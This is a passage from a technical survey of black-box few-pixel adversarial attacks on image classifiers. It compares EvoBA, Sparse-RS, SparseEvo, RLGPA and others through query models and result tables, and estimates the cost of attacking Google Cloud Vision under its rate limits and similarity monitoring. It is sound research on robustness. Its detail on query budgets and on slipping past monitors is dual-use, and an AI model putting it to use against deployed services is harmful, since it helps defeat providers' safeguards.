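$$p_j=\frac{k-j}{k}\cdot\frac{\gamma-j}{N-k}$$

Under greedy acceptance the search keeps such a swap and rejects any that would lose a helpful position, so j never falls. The expected number of steps is the sum of the average waits:

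$$\mathbb{E}[\text{steps}]=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\frac{1}{p_j}=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\frac{k\,(N-k)}{(k-j)(\gamma-j)}$$

The paper's example uses an image with 1,024 positions, as in CIFAR-10. Fifty of these positions are helpful, and the attack needs 10 of them and may change up to 20 positions in total. Finding the first helpful position takes about 20 steps, finding the tenth takes about 45, and the whole search takes about 300.

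If the search accepted every swap, its 20 positions would always be a random set. The chance that such a set holds 10 helpful positions is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10}\approx 1.4\times10^{-8}$$

or about one in 70 million. The exact probability is lower still, around one in 250 million. Greedy search is so much faster because it can find the helpful positions one at a time and hold on to them, while the other search has to find all ten at once.

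The ten spare positions also shorten the search. If only 10 positions are allowed and all 10 must be helpful, the same formula gives about 690 steps, because a nearly complete set has few positions that the search can drop without losing a helpful one. Croce and colleagues had already proved the formula for this stricter case on a linear classifier.

In real images, a colour that works at one position may fail at another, so pixels are not simply helpful or useless. Selective acceptance still helps in practice. When the paper made its own gradient-guided attack accept every candidate, the share of images still correctly classified rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 5 positions, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on the undefended ResNet-50 with 50. These gaps are far smaller than in the simplified model, as expected, because gradient-based proposals are not entirely random.

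### EvoBA in the same model

The paper does not apply its model to EvoBA. The figures in this part come from a separate calculation with the same numbers, which are 1,024 positions, 50 of them helpful, and 10 needed.

In EvoBA's pseudocode, the children of a generation share one position. If the best of their 30 colours is always good enough, a generation makes progress exactly when that position is a new helpful one. The expected number of draws is

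$$\sum_{j=0}^{9}\frac{1024}{50-j}\approx 226$$

Some draws repeat, so the attack changes about 201 different positions. At 30 queries per draw, it uses about 6,800 queries, compared with 300 for greedy swaps. It is also extremely unlikely to succeed with only 20 positions. It chooses positions at random and can't remove any, so it gets only one random set of 20, and the one-in-70-million bound applies to the whole run.

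EvoBA's released code, which gives each child its own position, does much better here. A generation of 30 children makes progress about three-quarters of the time. This rate depends on how often a random colour works, which the additive model leaves out, so the table shows two cases.

| Search | Every colour works | One colour in eight works |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy swaps, 20 positions allowed | 20 positions, 300 queries | 20 positions, 2,400 queries |
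| EvoBA, siblings share a position | 201 positions, 6,800 queries | about 205 positions, 6,900 queries |
| EvoBA, each child has its own position | about 13 positions, 400 queries | about 65 positions, 2,000 queries |

Drawing positions separately brings EvoBA's query count close to greedy swaps'. Swapping adds a firm limit on the number of changed pixels. In the harder case, the code's version of EvoBA uses slightly fewer queries than greedy swaps but changes three times as many positions, most of which contribute nothing.

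### Why undefended models fall much sooner

EvoBA changed about six positions in an average CIFAR-10 image and used 179 queries, far below most of these figures. This is probably because a classifier trained without a defence has many more than 50 helpful pixels and needs far fewer than ten of them changed. If 200 of the 1,024 positions were helpful and two were enough, a random set of 20 would succeed on the first query about 92% of the time. EvoBA with shared positions would need about 10 positions and 310 queries.

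Several results fit this picture. In Ilie and colleagues' random control, changing about 32 positions without any selection was enough for 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Sparse-RS needed a median of only 25 queries on VGG with 150 positions, so half of those images fell within two dozen swaps of a random start. And *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran Sparse-RS with 10,000 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at several limits:

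| Positions allowed | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22.0% |
| 5 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Changing ten pixels instead of three makes the attack succeed on nearly all the images that had resisted it. Since so many images withstand three changed pixels, a single pixel is probably too few for a large share of images.

The same paper also measured how much each changed pixel contributes. Restoring one at random raised the margin by an average of 2.4 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 on nine networks trained to resist attacks. The networks' scores aren't on a common scale, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the previous finding.

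Quick success also makes a search's weaknesses harder to see. If changing two or three well-chosen pixels is enough to fool a model, the attack ends before it adds many useless ones, so its ability to remove them hardly matters.

### Trading size against success

Sparse-RS stops at its first success and normally returns an image with all k positions changed, even if fewer would have been enough. Williams and Li's attack, SA-MOO, keeps searching after a success and tries to make the successful change smaller.

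One attack keeps a population of two altered images. In each round it exchanges some changed positions between them, then mutates the results with swaps like those of Sparse-RS. It sets each colour value at these positions to its maximum or minimum or, with probability 0.3, leaves it unchanged. A pixel whose three values are all unchanged no longer counts as altered. Random drawing produces this at only 2.7% of positions, so most of the reduction in changed pixels must come from selection.

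When SA-MOO compares two images, it prefers one that fools the classifier to one that does not. If both fool it, SA-MOO prefers the one whose perturbation has the smaller L2 norm, and if neither does, the one with the lower loss. SA-MOO can use the L2 norm in place of the pixel count because unchanged values add nothing to either.

Exchanging positions between the two images made no difference, which is not surprising since the two images in the population soon become similar. EvoBA has a single parent and probably loses little by leaving this step out.

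Williams and Li compare SA-MOO with a version of Sparse-RS that they adapted to use the same comparison rule and the same option of leaving values alone. These are their untargeted results on undefended classifiers, with 1,000 images per classifier:

| Classifier | k | Queries | SA-MOO | Adapted Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 1,000 | 91.5%, 18.9 positions | 90.1%, 20.3 positions |
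| ImageNet, MobileNet | 150 | 5,000 | 98.2%, 113.4 positions | 97.7%, 135.1 positions |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150 | 5,000 | 97.6%, 130.6 positions | 96.9%, 134.4 positions |

The CIFAR-10 row depends on an interpretation of a confusing caption. According to the caption, these figures are for a classifier with a noise defence, but the text describes the defended results as slightly worse, so the two halves of the table are probably swapped.

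The success rates differ by only about one standard error in each row, which isn't evidence of a real difference. SA-MOO changes 3% to 16% fewer pixels. The comparison again omits EvoBA, and the adapted Sparse-RS looks rather weak. It succeeded on only 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images with 24 positions, whereas the original succeeded on almost all images with 10, using ten times as many queries and a different network. Either the small query budget or the adaptation may have lowered its success rate.

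The L2 sizes that Williams and Li report can't be ordinary L2 norms of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing all three color channels of 24 pixels by the full range gives a norm of at most √72 ≈ 8.5, but they report averages of up to 21.1 on CIFAR-10 for attacks limited to 24 pixels. These averages would be consistent with squared norms, which can reach 72.

### Learning which pixels to keep

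Sparse-RS keeps no record of rejected swaps. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) tries to use them to guide later swaps. If removing a pixel has made the attack's result worse several times, that pixel is probably important and the attack should stop trying to replace it.

BruSLeAttack first draws an image of random corner colours and keeps it for the whole attack. To recolour a position, it copies the colour at that position from the random image, so the search only has to choose a mask, a list of k positions to copy. It starts by querying several random masks and keeps the best. In each later round it keeps most of the mask's positions, replaces the rest, and accepts the new mask if the loss falls. As in Sparse-RS, the number of replacements shrinks over time.

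Each position has a weight that affects its chance of staying in the mask or entering it. The weight comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and the attack updates it by adding

$$s=\frac{a+0.01}{n+0.01}-1$$

to a starting value. Here n counts the rounds in which the position was in the mask, and a counts the times its removal failed to lower the loss. (The printed update rule counts additions instead of removals, but the accompanying text and the purpose of the method both point to removals.)

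Suppose the starting value is 1 and two positions have each been in the mask for 20 rounds. Removing the first has backfired five times, so its weight is 1 + 5.01/20.01 − 1 ≈ 0.25. Removing the second has never backfired, so its weight is about 0.0005. BruSLeAttack is then about 500 times as likely to keep the first in any one draw. A position it has never tried still has a weight of 1, which encourages exploration.

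When the attack picks new positions, it also favours those where the random image differs most from the original, to avoid wasting queries on replacing a pixel with one of nearly the same colour.

Vo and colleagues point out that fixing the colour at each position makes the search space eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS. The smaller space need not make a random try more likely to help, since a random position is no more likely to have a good colour. The gain may come from learning, because the colour at a position never changes, so what the attack learns about it stays true. The drawback is that a position with an unsuitable colour is useless for the rest of the attack.

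Vo and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer changed pixels than Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries on several models. In one example, a targeted attack that made the models classify a minibus as a warplane changed 80 pixels on two ResNet-50 models and 220 on a vision transformer. A single image is weak evidence about the models in general.

Other researchers use BruSLeAttack as a benchmark. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls it the state of the art among sparse attacks that read scores, and tests against it with 10 and 30 positions on CIFAR-10 and with 100 and 300 on ImageNet. *GreedyPixel* (2025), another attack, uses it as the sparse baseline. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, however, uses Sparse-RS as its black-box reference and doesn't run BruSLeAttack.

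### Borrowed pixels and painted strokes

Pixle only rearranges an image's existing pixels, so it can't introduce new colours. Unlike Sparse-RS, it can't add a pure red dot to a grey street scene. Each change will often be weaker as a result, but it should also stand out less.

*STROKE* adds filled rectangles, called strokes, each with a random centre, angle and colour. In the main untargeted tests at the 2% setting, a stroke measures 24 by 2 pixels, or about 48 positions. To add a stroke, the attack tries 25 random ones and keeps the one that gives the true class the lowest probability, even if that probability is higher than it was without a new stroke. This phase is very close to EvoBA with one large "pixel" per generation and a separate position for each child. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attack refines them one at a time. It removes a stroke, tries 25 replacements,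 and accepts a replacement only if it lowers the true class's probability.

The baseline figures in the paper's main comparison come from earlier work. For one setting, the team also reran two other attacks on the same 500 ImageNet images and hardware. The classifier was a ResNet-50, the limit was 10,000 queries, and the area was nominally 2%, or about 1,000 positions. A failed attack counted as 10,000 queries.

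| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

IMPACT evolves irregular patches made of several pieces, and Patch-RS is the version of Sparse-RS that moves and recolours a single patch. STROKE needs about half as many queries as Patch-RS and only 5% fewer than IMPACT, but it runs much faster than IMPACT. The test does not include EvoBA or the attacks that scatter single pixels.

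The area limits are not equal, however. STROKE starts refining when the average coverage over the whole batch of images reaches 2%, so individual images can exceed 2%. Images that already fool the classifier receive no more strokes. If 90% of a batch had succeeded at 1% coverage, the average would reach 2% only when the remaining images averaged 11%, though a separate cap on the number of strokes may stop them before that. Some of STROKE's extra successes could therefore come from covering a larger area of the difficult images.

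The number of strokes tried per addition plays the same role as EvoBA's generation size G. Raising it from 10 to 25 to 50 increased the success rate from 95.4% to 98.4% to 99.8%. Excluding failures, the mean number of queries also rose, from about 475 to 646 to 930. The reported mean is lowest at 25 because it counts each failure as 10,000 queries. A larger generation uses more queries per success here too, but it succeeds on some images where a smaller one fails.

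In a preliminary test, the team photographed altered images with a phone from 20 cm away. STROKE's success rate dropped from 99% to 46%, even though strokes look more like real scratches than scattered pixels do. IMPACT's rate dropped from 85% to 52%.

### What replacing earlier changes is worth

Because its first phase resembles EvoBA so closely, STROKE offers the most direct evidence on what EvoBA misses by never revising a change. The team ran the attack on ResNet-50 with and without the refining phase, using strokes of 18 by 2 pixels:

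| Nominal coverage | Adding only | Adding and refining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.0% | 84.6% |
| 2% | 95.6% | 99.4% |

Refining helps most when the attack can change only a small area, as the additive model predicts. When the area is larger, the attack can succeed even if some of its changes are useless.

The two versions used different numbers of queries because the adding-only version stops when the first phase ends. At the 1% setting, that phase must end within roughly 1,000 queries, even if the successful images are barely covered, which left about 9,000 for refining. Part of the gain comes from searching longer. But an attack that can only add can't use those extra queries without covering more of the image. EvoBA has the same problem when it reaches its pixel limit with half its query budget left.

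GreedyPixel's performance also suggests that it helps to revise the choice of pixels. The attack sets pixels one at a time, in a fixed order taken from the gradient at the original image. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* allowed it 10 positions on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it left 36.8% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.1% for Sparse-RS. The lack of revision is only part of the reason for this gap, because the gradient is also a poor guide to which pixels matter on this network.

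An attack can also work entirely by restoring the source image's pixels. *An Evolutionary-Based Black-Box Attack to Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) describes an evolutionary search that produces an image made mostly of the source image's pixels, with a few from a target image. SparseEvo, the label-only attack by Vo and colleagues, also uses an image of another class.

The improvement to EvoBA that would take the fewest extra queries is the restoring pass described earlier. In the additive model with shared positions, it would cut the changed positions from 201 to 10 with about 201 extra queries. On real classifiers, it could reduce the number of changed positions only slightly on CIFAR-10, where EvoBA already changes few, but much more on ImageNet. A pass at the end can't help an attack that reaches its pixel limit before it succeeds. For those images, EvoBA would have to swap pixels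 during the search, and it could make many of the swaps with the queries it now leaves unused at the limit.

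## What if the model returns only a label?

EvoBA, SimBA and AutoZOOM all compare scores, so they don't work as designed when the classifier returns only its top class. Every altered image gets the same label until that class changes. Label-only few-pixel attacks instead start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, then restore original pixels as long as the label stays wrong.

Without scores, all of EvoBA's children tie until one is misclassified, so EvoBA chooses each parent arbitrarily and accumulates random pixel changes. SimBA can't detect a fall in the true class's probability, so it discards every direction and stays at the original image unless a single small step changes the label. The two nearby images that AutoZOOM compares almost always have the same label, so the misclassification part of its estimated slope is zero.

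### Restoring pixels instead of changing them

Once an image is misclassified, the attacker can measure progress by how few pixels are changed, which takes no queries to count. The attacker needs the model only to check whether the label is still wrong.

The attacker can record the state of the search as a mask v with one bit per pixel position. A 1 means that the position still has the colour of the starting image x′, and a 0 means that it has its original colour from x again:

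$$\tilde x_i=(1-v_i)\,x_i+v_i\,x'_i$$

In a targeted attack, x′ is a photograph of the target class. In an untargeted attack, it is usually the original image with enough noise added that the model misclassifies it.

Suppose a picture of a cat has only six pixels, and the attack starts from a picture of a dog. The classifier answers "dog" if pixel 6 comes from the dog picture, or if pixels 2 and 5 both do. The attacker doesn't know this rule and tries to restore the cat's pixels in the order 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

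| Query | Mask | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111111 | dog | starting image |
| 2 | 111110 | dog | pixel 6 stays restored |
| 3 | 011110 | dog | pixel 1 stays restored |
| 4 | 001110 | cat | undo pixel 2 |
| 5 | 010110 | dog | pixel 3 stays restored |
| 6 | 010010 | dog | pixel 4 stays restored |
| 7 | 010000 | cat | undo pixel 5 |

The search ends with two changed pixels, and restoring either one would bring back the label "cat". Changing pixel 6 alone would have been enough, but the search restored that pixel first and can't change it again. EvoBA has the opposite limitation, since it can't restore a pixel it has changed.

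### Pointwise restores one value at a time

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack of this kind called Pointwise. It adds salt-and-pepper noise until the image is misclassified, then repeatedly goes through the changed pixels, restoring each one it can while keeping the image misclassified, until it can't restore any more. This works well on small images. According to *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), Pointwise changed a median of 9 pixels on an undefended MNIST network, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box L0 attack changed a mean of 8.5.

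Vo and colleagues explain that Pointwise is slow on large images because it tests one colour value per query, and an ImageNet picture has 150,528 of them. After 20,000 queries, their targeted Pointwise attacks still altered a median of 99.75% of pixel positions.

Pointwise is more effective than this figure suggests. With 20,000 queries it can restore up to 13.3% of the colour values, but a position counts as restored only when all three of its values are. If the order is random, that happens at about 0.133³ ≈ 0.2% of positions, which would leave 99.8% changed, almost the same as the reported figure. So Pointwise probably ran out of queries while nearly all its restorations were still succeeding.

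Vo and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, restoring several values per query, on 100 pairs of ImageNet images and compared it with their own attack, SparseEvo. The table gives the mean share of positions that remained changed.

| Attack | 2,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 1 value per query | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pointwise, 8 values | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
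| Pointwise, 32 values | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Pointwise, 128 values | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| SparseEvo | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Restoring pixels in large groups is faster at first but slows down as fewer changed pixels remain, because a large group becomes more likely to contain one the attack needs. Suppose L pixels are still changed and the attack needs s of them. A random group of g pixels contains none of the needed ones with probability of roughly e^(−gs/L), so a query restores about g·e^(−gs/L) pixels on average. This average is largest at g = L/s, so the group size should shrink in proportion to the number of pixels still changed. If the attack needs 20 pixels, the best group size is 50 when 1,000 are still changed but only 5 when 100 are.

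### SparseEvo restores whole positions in shrinking groups

SparseEvo keeps a population of ten masks and restores all three colours of a position together. It runs as follows:

1. Make ten masks from the starting image, each with a random 0.4% of positions restored (about 200 on ImageNet). Redraw any mask that loses the wrong label.
2. Pick two masks at random, leaving out the best one, and combine them by taking each bit from either with equal probability. This is the crossover.
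3. Copy the best mask, and restore every position that is restored in the combined mask.
4. Mutate the copy by restoring a small random share of the positions still changed. The share is 0.1% for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 4% for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10.
5. Query the resulting image. If the label is no longer wrong (or no longer the target), discard the mask. Otherwise, replace the worst mask in the population if the new image has a smaller L2 distance from the original.

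The evolutionary part of SparseEvo seems to do very little after the start. Once a position is restored, no step changes it again, so a new mask's changed positions are always a subset of the best mask's. Any new mask that keeps the wrong label therefore becomes the best. After about ten successes, these masks have replaced the whole initial population, and each older mask includes all of the best mask's changed positions. Combining two older masks then restores nothing new, so step 3 has no effect. From that point, SparseEvo as published is a greedy search that restores random groups of positions, with the groups shrinking over time. Vo and colleagues found that population size had little effect on the results, which fits this reading.

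Their main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table converts the reported medians into changed pixel positions. PGD₀, the white-box attack, has no query budget.

| Test | Query budget | SparseEvo | Pointwise | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 26 | 805 | 72 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | about 40 | about 60 | about 25 |
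| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | about 380 | about 50,050 | about 310 |

Untargeted attacks make most of their progress early. On CIFAR-10, SparseEvo's median number of changed positions was the same with 200 queries as with 500. Targeted attacks on ImageNet need far more queries, and halving the budget raised the median from 380 positions to about 2,560.

Vo and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and compared it with the ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. In untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries and up to about 100 changed positions, the transformer still classified 35% of images correctly and the ResNet 17%. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries and about 1,000 positions, the ResNet was more robust. The attack failed on 66.8% of attempts against it and 20% against the transformer. With 20,000 queries, the attack failed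 on just over 2% for both. Neither network is clearly more robust overall, because the ranking depends on the attacker's goal and budget.

Label-only attacks built for L2 don't convert easily to few-pixel attacks. Vo and colleagues adapted one, HopSkipJump, by reducing its result to a small number of pixels after each step. On CIFAR-10 it still changed 94% of positions after 20,000 queries, compared with 2.5% for SparseEvo, because each new step altered the whole image again. But by their description, the adapted version kept the pixels that differed least from the original, which are probably the least useful ones.

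### RLGPA learns what to restore next

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to choose the next restorations. A small neural network picks one of seven actions, each of which combines a group size with an order for testing the groups. Groups contain about 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the channel entries still changed. There are three possible orders:

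- entries with the smallest changes first
- random groups, starting with those that have the largest average change
- groups whose entries have the best record in earlier tests on the same image, which Zhou and colleagues call "Memory"

RLGPA tests up to 32 groups, one query each, and keeps every restoration that preserves the wrong label. It then forms new groups from the remaining entries, and the network chooses again. The network receives the attack's progress, recent results and remaining budget, but not the image. Its reward depends mainly on how much of the tested material the attack restored.

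The main targeted tests used 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. Sparsity here is the share of channel entries still changed.

| Classifier | Query budget | Sparsity limit | RLGPA | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2,000 | 1% | 61% | 25% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 75.5% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 20,000 | 0.5% | 73.0% | 15.5% |

Pointwise succeeded on none of the CIFAR-10 images at this limit. The gaps between RLGPA and SparseEvo are much too large to be chance, but counting changed entries favours RLGPA, because it can restore the three colours of a position separately, while SparseEvo restores all three or none. On CIFAR-10, RLGPA's median result has 26 changed entries, which could lie at anywhere from 9 to 26 positions. SparseEvo's median is about 56 entries, at 18 or 19 positions, so RLGPA may not change fewer positions.

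In the untargeted comparison, Zhou and colleagues report median sparsities for SparseEvo that are about three to four times those in Vo and colleagues' own tests. RLGPA's medians are still around half of Vo and colleagues' figures, so it still changes fewer entries, but its lead is smaller than Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggests. The targeted baselines don't have this discrepancy.

RLGPA also needs its full budget. After 1,000 queries in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it had reached 5% sparsity on only 24% of images, compared with 90% for SparseEvo. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the time the network needs to learn, but the group sizes could explain it more simply. Even if every restoration succeeded, RLGPA would need about 600 queries to bring a CIFAR-10 image down to 5% using its largest groups. SparseEvo, which restores 1% of the remaining positions per query in these attacks,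 would need only about 300.

### What the controls establish

Zhou and colleagues ran several versions of RLGPA on another 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, with the same starting images and 2,000 queries each:

| How RLGPA chooses its actions | Success at 1% sparsity | Median entries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, carried over between images | 59% | 24.5 |
| Always Memory order with medium groups | 57% | 25.5 |
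| Fixed schedule | 50% | 30.5 |
| Random choice | 46% | not given |
| Learned, but reset for each image | 21% | 122.5 |

The learned choice is significantly better than a random one, but not significantly better than the fixed Memory rule or the fixed schedule. Learning the group size also gave no significant improvement. This is partly due to the design, because all three sizes round up to a single entry once 250 or fewer entries are left. The 1% limit on CIFAR-10 is about 30 entries, so there is only one size to use in the last and hardest part of the search.

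The Memory order probably works well because it avoids repeating failed tests. A successful test removes an entry from the list, so the remaining entries have only failures on record, and Memory puts those with the fewest failures first. With single entries, this means testing each one in turn, much as Pointwise does. The other two orders can keep testing the same entries at the front of the list after they have failed. Late in the attack, Memory with medium groups restored 0.459 entries per query, while the other two orders restored 0.038 and 0.096 at the same group size.

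The network learns something that carries over to new images. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained it on 40 images, froze it and tried it on 20 others. The median number of changed entries was 23, compared with 165 for the untrained network, and the result improved on all 20. The test used only one data set and one classifier, so it doesn't show that the training would help against a different classifier.

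The budget of 2,000 queries covers only the current image, and training the network on 40 earlier images takes about 80,000 more. An attacker with a single image would have to start with an untrained network, which favors some options arbitrarily and does worse than choosing at random. The fixed Memory rule is better for that attacker because it needs no earlier images and does about as well as the trained network.

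### What losing the scores costs

Vo and colleagues expect attacks that use scores to need fewer queries than attacks that use only labels. Measuring the difference requires testing both kinds of attack with the same goal on the same classifier. Croce and Hein ran such a test with untargeted attacks, comparing CornerSearch, which uses scores, with Pointwise, which uses only labels and was restarted ten times per image.

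| Measure | Pointwise | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, median pixels changed | 8 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, median pixels changed | 3 | 2 |
| MNIST, images still correct with 15 pixels allowed | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, images still correct with 10 pixels allowed | 15.2% | 2.2% |

Without scores, an attacker needs only one more pixel for the typical image. The difference is greater on difficult images, and with a limit of ten pixels, about 13 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images resist the attack. The test doesn't measure how the lack of scores affects the number of queries needed. CornerSearch, which uses scores, starts by testing 8,192 one-pixel changes for each CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker with scores and a small query budget would do worse than these figures suggest.

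Ilie and colleagues' random control is another matched comparison, because it uses only whether the classifier is wrong. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it did much worse than EvoBA in both success rate and number of changed positions. The gap probably overstates the effect of losing scores, since the control never restores a pixel. Trying to restore each changed position once would take about 32 more queries per success and turn the control into a crude version of Pointwise.

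Label-only attacks are expected to need more queries than score-based attacks, but how many more is unclear. Vo and colleagues report in their BruSLeAttack paper that label-only sparse attacks are less query-efficient than attacks designed to use scores, which supports the expectation but doesn't give a general ratio. Zhou and colleagues leave score-based attacks out of their query comparisons because a score reply contains more information than a label, and Croce and colleagues leave label-only attacks out of their study of Sparse-RS.

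No published test seems to compare EvoBA, SimBA or AutoZOOM with SparseEvo or RLGPA on the same classifier. On CIFAR-10, SparseEvo changed a median of five positions within 200 queries against a ResNet-18, while EvoBA averaged six positions and 179 queries against a ResNet-50. Because the classifiers differ, the similarity of these results is not evidence that scores give an attacker little help.

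## How many queries can an attacker of a deployed system make?

An attacker willing to pay can send a commercial image-labelling service tens of thousands of queries about one image. At Google's list price, 10,000 queries cost $15, and Google's default rate limit allows that many in under six minutes. A provider that watches for long runs of nearly identical images could end an attack much sooner. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can run the model privately, without a provider's query limits.

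### What queries cost

Google Cloud Vision returns a list of labels for each image a customer sends. In 2019, Guo and colleagues gave its price as $1.50 per 1,000 images. They estimated that some rival attacks would cost up to $150 per image, or 100,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues had made a similar calculation for Clarifai, whose service detects images unsuitable for work. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

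Google's price was the same in September 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision 价格*, the Chinese edition of its price list, lists 1,000 free labelled images a month for each customer, then a charge of $1.50 per 1,000 up to five million images and $1.00 per 1,000 beyond that. Google Cloud's pricing document for British public-sector buyers (2026) still describes consumption-based charges, with no standard discount.

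| Queries | Roughly enough for | List price | With the free allowance | Time at the default speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | EvoBA on an average CIFAR-10 image | $0.30 | $0 | 7 seconds |
| 1,200 | EvoBA on an average ImageNet image | $1.80 | $0.30 | 40 seconds |
| 10,000 | the full budget in many few-pixel tests | $15.00 | $13.50 | 5.6 minutes |

At these prices, recent attacks differ very little in cost per image. EvoBA uses 453 fewer queries than AutoZOOM on ImageNet, which saves 68 cents, and 28 fewer than SimBA on CIFAR-10, which saves four cents. The earlier step from ZOO to AutoZOOM saved much more, since ZOO's average of 2.2 million queries per ImageNet image would cost about $3,340.

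Query efficiency becomes important again when someone attacks many images. Attacking 1,000 images costs about $1,800 at 1,200 queries each and about $12,500 at 10,000 queries each, even with the lower price after the first five million queries. This matters to researchers who want to measure a service's robustness on a decent sample, perhaps more than to an attacker who needs only one image to work.

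### Speed limits and waiting time

Google Cloud allows 1,800 label-detection images per minute by default. A customer can put up to 16 images in one request, but each image counts toward the per-minute limit. Customers can ask for a higher limit by giving a justification, which Google reviews.

The published quotas include no daily cap on label detection. At 1,800 images per minute, an attacker could send about 2.6 million a day for around $3,900. That is enough for some 2,000 average ImageNet attacks with EvoBA. The quota limits how fast an attack can run, but hardly limits how many queries it can make on one image. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2018 that rate limits and slow replies made earlier attacks on commercial systems impractical, but those attacks needed millions of queries.

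Slow replies delay some attacks more than others, but not by enough to stop a patient attacker. Suppose the service takes half a second to answer a request, however many images it contains. EvoBA(1,15) can send each generation as one request, so its 83 rounds on an average ImageNet image would take about 41 seconds, which is also the fastest pace the quota allows. AutoZOOM would take about seven minutes for its 850 rounds, and cosine SimBA would take almost eleven minutes if it sent one image at a time.

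Time limits an attacker much more when each query requires physical work. Someone testing altered road signs in front of a real car's camera might find even 200 queries unmanageable.

### Monitoring for similar images

Google Cloud describes quotas as a way to share resources fairly and prevent overload. Under a quota alone, 1,000 different photographs count the same as 1,000 versions of one photograph. To detect attacks, a provider can also compare the images with each other.

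Such a monitor generally reduces each image to a short fingerprint, designed so that similar images have similar fingerprints. It compares the new fingerprint with those of the customer's recent images. If too many of these fingerprints are close to each other, the provider can refuse further queries, suspend the account or ask a person to look at the images.

A few-pixel search sends many nearly identical images. Two children from the same EvoBA(1,15) generation differ at no more than two of an ImageNet picture's 50,176 pixel positions. The final adversarial image differs from the original at only about 82 positions on average, or 0.16%. If a provider blocked a customer after 50 similar images, EvoBA(1,15) would complete only three generations and change three pixels.

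Honest customers also send similar images. A security camera produces thousands of nearly identical frames, and an app may upload the same photograph again after a failed connection. A strict threshold would block these customers, while a loose one would leave room for an efficient attack. The threshold of 50 is only an illustration, and a service that classifies video would probably need a much higher one.

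Monitoring can add risks to an attack that the number of queries doesn't measure. An average ImageNet attack has a list price of $1.86, but the attacker also risks losing the account, or having a person discover the attack before it succeeds. A website might also penalise a user for every upload that its filter recognises as a banned image. The filter would recognise every image EvoBA sends until the attack succeeds, so an attack with 179 queries would bring 178 penalties. A site that closed accounts after five penalties would end the attack within the first generation, although the list price of all 179 queries is only 27 cents.

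### Three ways a service can restrict the attacker

Ilyas and colleagues describe three settings in which the attacker has less than unlimited access to every class probability:

- In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the probabilities but can make only a fixed number of queries, because of time or money.
- In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top k classes. The scores need not be probabilities, and k can be as low as 1.
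- In the label-only setting, the attacker sees the top k labels in order, without scores. Ilyas and colleagues give Google Photos as an example. With k = 1, this is the usual label-only attack.

A real service can combine these restrictions, for instance by charging for each query and hiding most of the scores. EvoBA's untargeted search can work with partial information even when k = 1, because it only ranks the top class's scores.

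Ilyas and colleagues tested one attack for each of the three settings on Inception-v3, the ImageNet network that AutoZOOM also attacked. All three attacks were targeted and could change every channel entry by up to 0.05. In the query-limited setting, the natural evolution strategy attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, using at most one million queries per image.

With partial information, the target class usually doesn't appear in the reply for the original image, so the attacker has no score to improve. The attack starts instead from a photograph of the target class. It alternates between moving this photograph closer to the original image and raising the target's score, while keeping the target in the top k. With k = 1, it succeeded on 93.6% of images and used a median of 49,624 queries per image, which would cost about $74 at Google's current price.

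In the label-only setting, the attack estimates a substitute for the missing score. It makes 50 copies of the image, adds slight random noise to each, and checks how often, and how high in the list, the target label appears. If the label appears for most of the copies, the image is probably well inside the target class. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries, or about $4,050, per image.

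The median number of queries is 54 times as high as with a score, close to the increase expected from replacing each score with 50 noisy queries. The increase therefore mostly reflects this particular substitute and is little guide to how many queries an attacker needs when the system returns only a label. SparseEvo's targeted few-pixel attacks on ImageNet used only labels and a budget of 20,000 queries, which would cost $30, though its limits on changes to the image were entirely different.

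### Three tests on Google Cloud Vision

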